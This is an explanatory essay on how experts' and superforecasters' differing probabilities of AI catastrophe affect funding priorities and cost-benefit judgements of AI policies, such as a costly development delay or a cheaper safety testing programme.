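Large disagreements about probability don't always lead to different priorities. With one exception, both groups in the XPT gave AI the largest share of resources on every allocation question. The exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters divided an entire $50 billion budget and gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was currently underfunded but that nuclear risk deserved more money in total.

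Someone dividing a fixed budget among risks needs to know how the risks compare, and the groups can agree on that even if they disagree about how large each risk is. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear weapons, so AI could be their priority even at a low probability. The choice of group matters more to someone deciding how large the whole budget should be, because that decision depends on the actual probabilities.

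The pace of AI progress can also change how a budget should be split. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. Experts disagreed partly because they had different views of what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it will play a part in nearly every kind of disaster, while others saw the other main risks as separate from AI.

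Machine-learning researchers also agree more about what to do than about the danger. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that they broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks from AI deserves higher priority, even though they disagreed about how likely outcomes as bad as extinction are.

LEAP's groups are closer still on whether AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such a disaster did happen, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A government deciding whether to protect its power grid from AI-related failures therefore has little reason to worry about which group to believe.

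A catastrophe would almost certainly also count as one of these smaller events. The ratio of each group's median for a catastrophe by 2050 to its median for a smaller event therefore roughly indicates how often its members expect such harm to become catastrophic. This ratio is 3.2% for the experts (2% ÷ 62%) and 1.3% for the superforecasters (0.88% ÷ 70%). Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that people can observe smaller losses, which may tell them something about the larger risks. But the groups already agree about the smaller losses. Evidence about how well governments and companies contain those losses would do more to show which group is right.

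### One policy that depends on the group, and one that doesn't

Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. Suppose also that governments are willing to spend $1 million to save a life. The policy is worth

probability of catastrophe × 0.1 × 800 million × $1 million

The policy would save an expected 4 million lives, worth $4 trillion, using the LEAP experts' estimate of 5%, or 1.92 million lives, worth $1.92 trillion, using the superforecasters' 2.4%. If the policy were a long delay in AI development that cost $3 trillion in lost growth, it would be worth the cost only on the experts' estimate. If it were a $100 billion safety testing programme, it would easily be worth the cost on either estimate.

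| Estimate | Probability | Value of the policy | If it costs $3 trillion | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 2.4% | $1.92 trillion | Fails | Passes |
| Experts, no assumption | 5% | $4 trillion | Passes | Passes |
| Experts, slow progress | 2% | $1.6 trillion | Fails | Passes |
| Experts, rapid progress | 10% | $8 trillion | Passes | Passes |
| Superforecasters, rapid progress | About 4.8% | About $3.8 trillion | Passes | Passes |

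The example leaves out future generations and treats a life saved in 2090 like one saved today. It also assumes that the policy works equally well whatever the pace of progress. Under these assumptions, the choice of group matters only if the policy costs between $1.92 trillion and $4 trillion. The range is wider for groups that disagree more. But the cheaper policy would be worth its cost even on the 0.12% estimate of FRI's skeptics, because cutting that risk to 8 billion people by a tenth would save an expected 960,000 lives, worth $960 billion.

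Clear evidence about the pace of progress would settle the $3 trillion decision whichever group governments deferred to. The policy would pass on either group's estimate if progress was rapid. If progress was slow, it would fail on the experts' 2% and presumably on the superforecasters' lower figure too. But a delay might work only if governments started it before progress became rapid, so they may have to decide before they have that evidence, while the choice of group still matters.

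The policy's effectiveness matters just as much as the choice of group. If the delay removed only 5% of the risk, it would be worth $2 trillion on the experts' estimate and fail for both groups. If it removed 20%, it would be worth $3.84 trillion on the superforecasters' estimate and pass for both. The groups' headline probabilities don't measure how well a particular policy would work.

Forecasters may also have already factored in future policies. A commenter on Hanania's post suggested that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, it would be a mistake to use their low estimates to argue against regulation. This is a serious problem for anyone putting the superforecasters' 2.4% into the formula, because the superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030. Without such restrictions, the risk could be higher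 than 2.4%, which would make a policy to reduce it worth more.

Another commenter argued that the response should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because either way the risk needs to be reduced by several orders of magnitude. That is right for cheap measures, but a very expensive measure could be worthwhile at 17% and not at 2%.

Decisions also depend on how much risk people will accept. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that, in a survey on AI and national security, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Two respondents who gave very different probabilities could both be in that 61% if their thresholds also differed.

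A fixed threshold can make the choice of group irrelevant. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Both of LEAP's groups put the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 far below that. But the specialists who rated 24 AI risks under a much milder definition of catastrophe put most of them above 10%. Five of the risks stayed above 10% even when the specialists assumed cost-effective safeguards.

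*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to basing policy on any of these estimates, because no validated method produced them. It argues that governments must be able to justify their policies to the public, especially costly ones, and shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is strongest against the $3 trillion delay, which a government could defend only by explaining why it trusted the experts over the superforecasters. It is much weaker against the $100 billion programme, which would pay for itself on the superforecasters' estimate even if it removed only about 0.5% of the risk.
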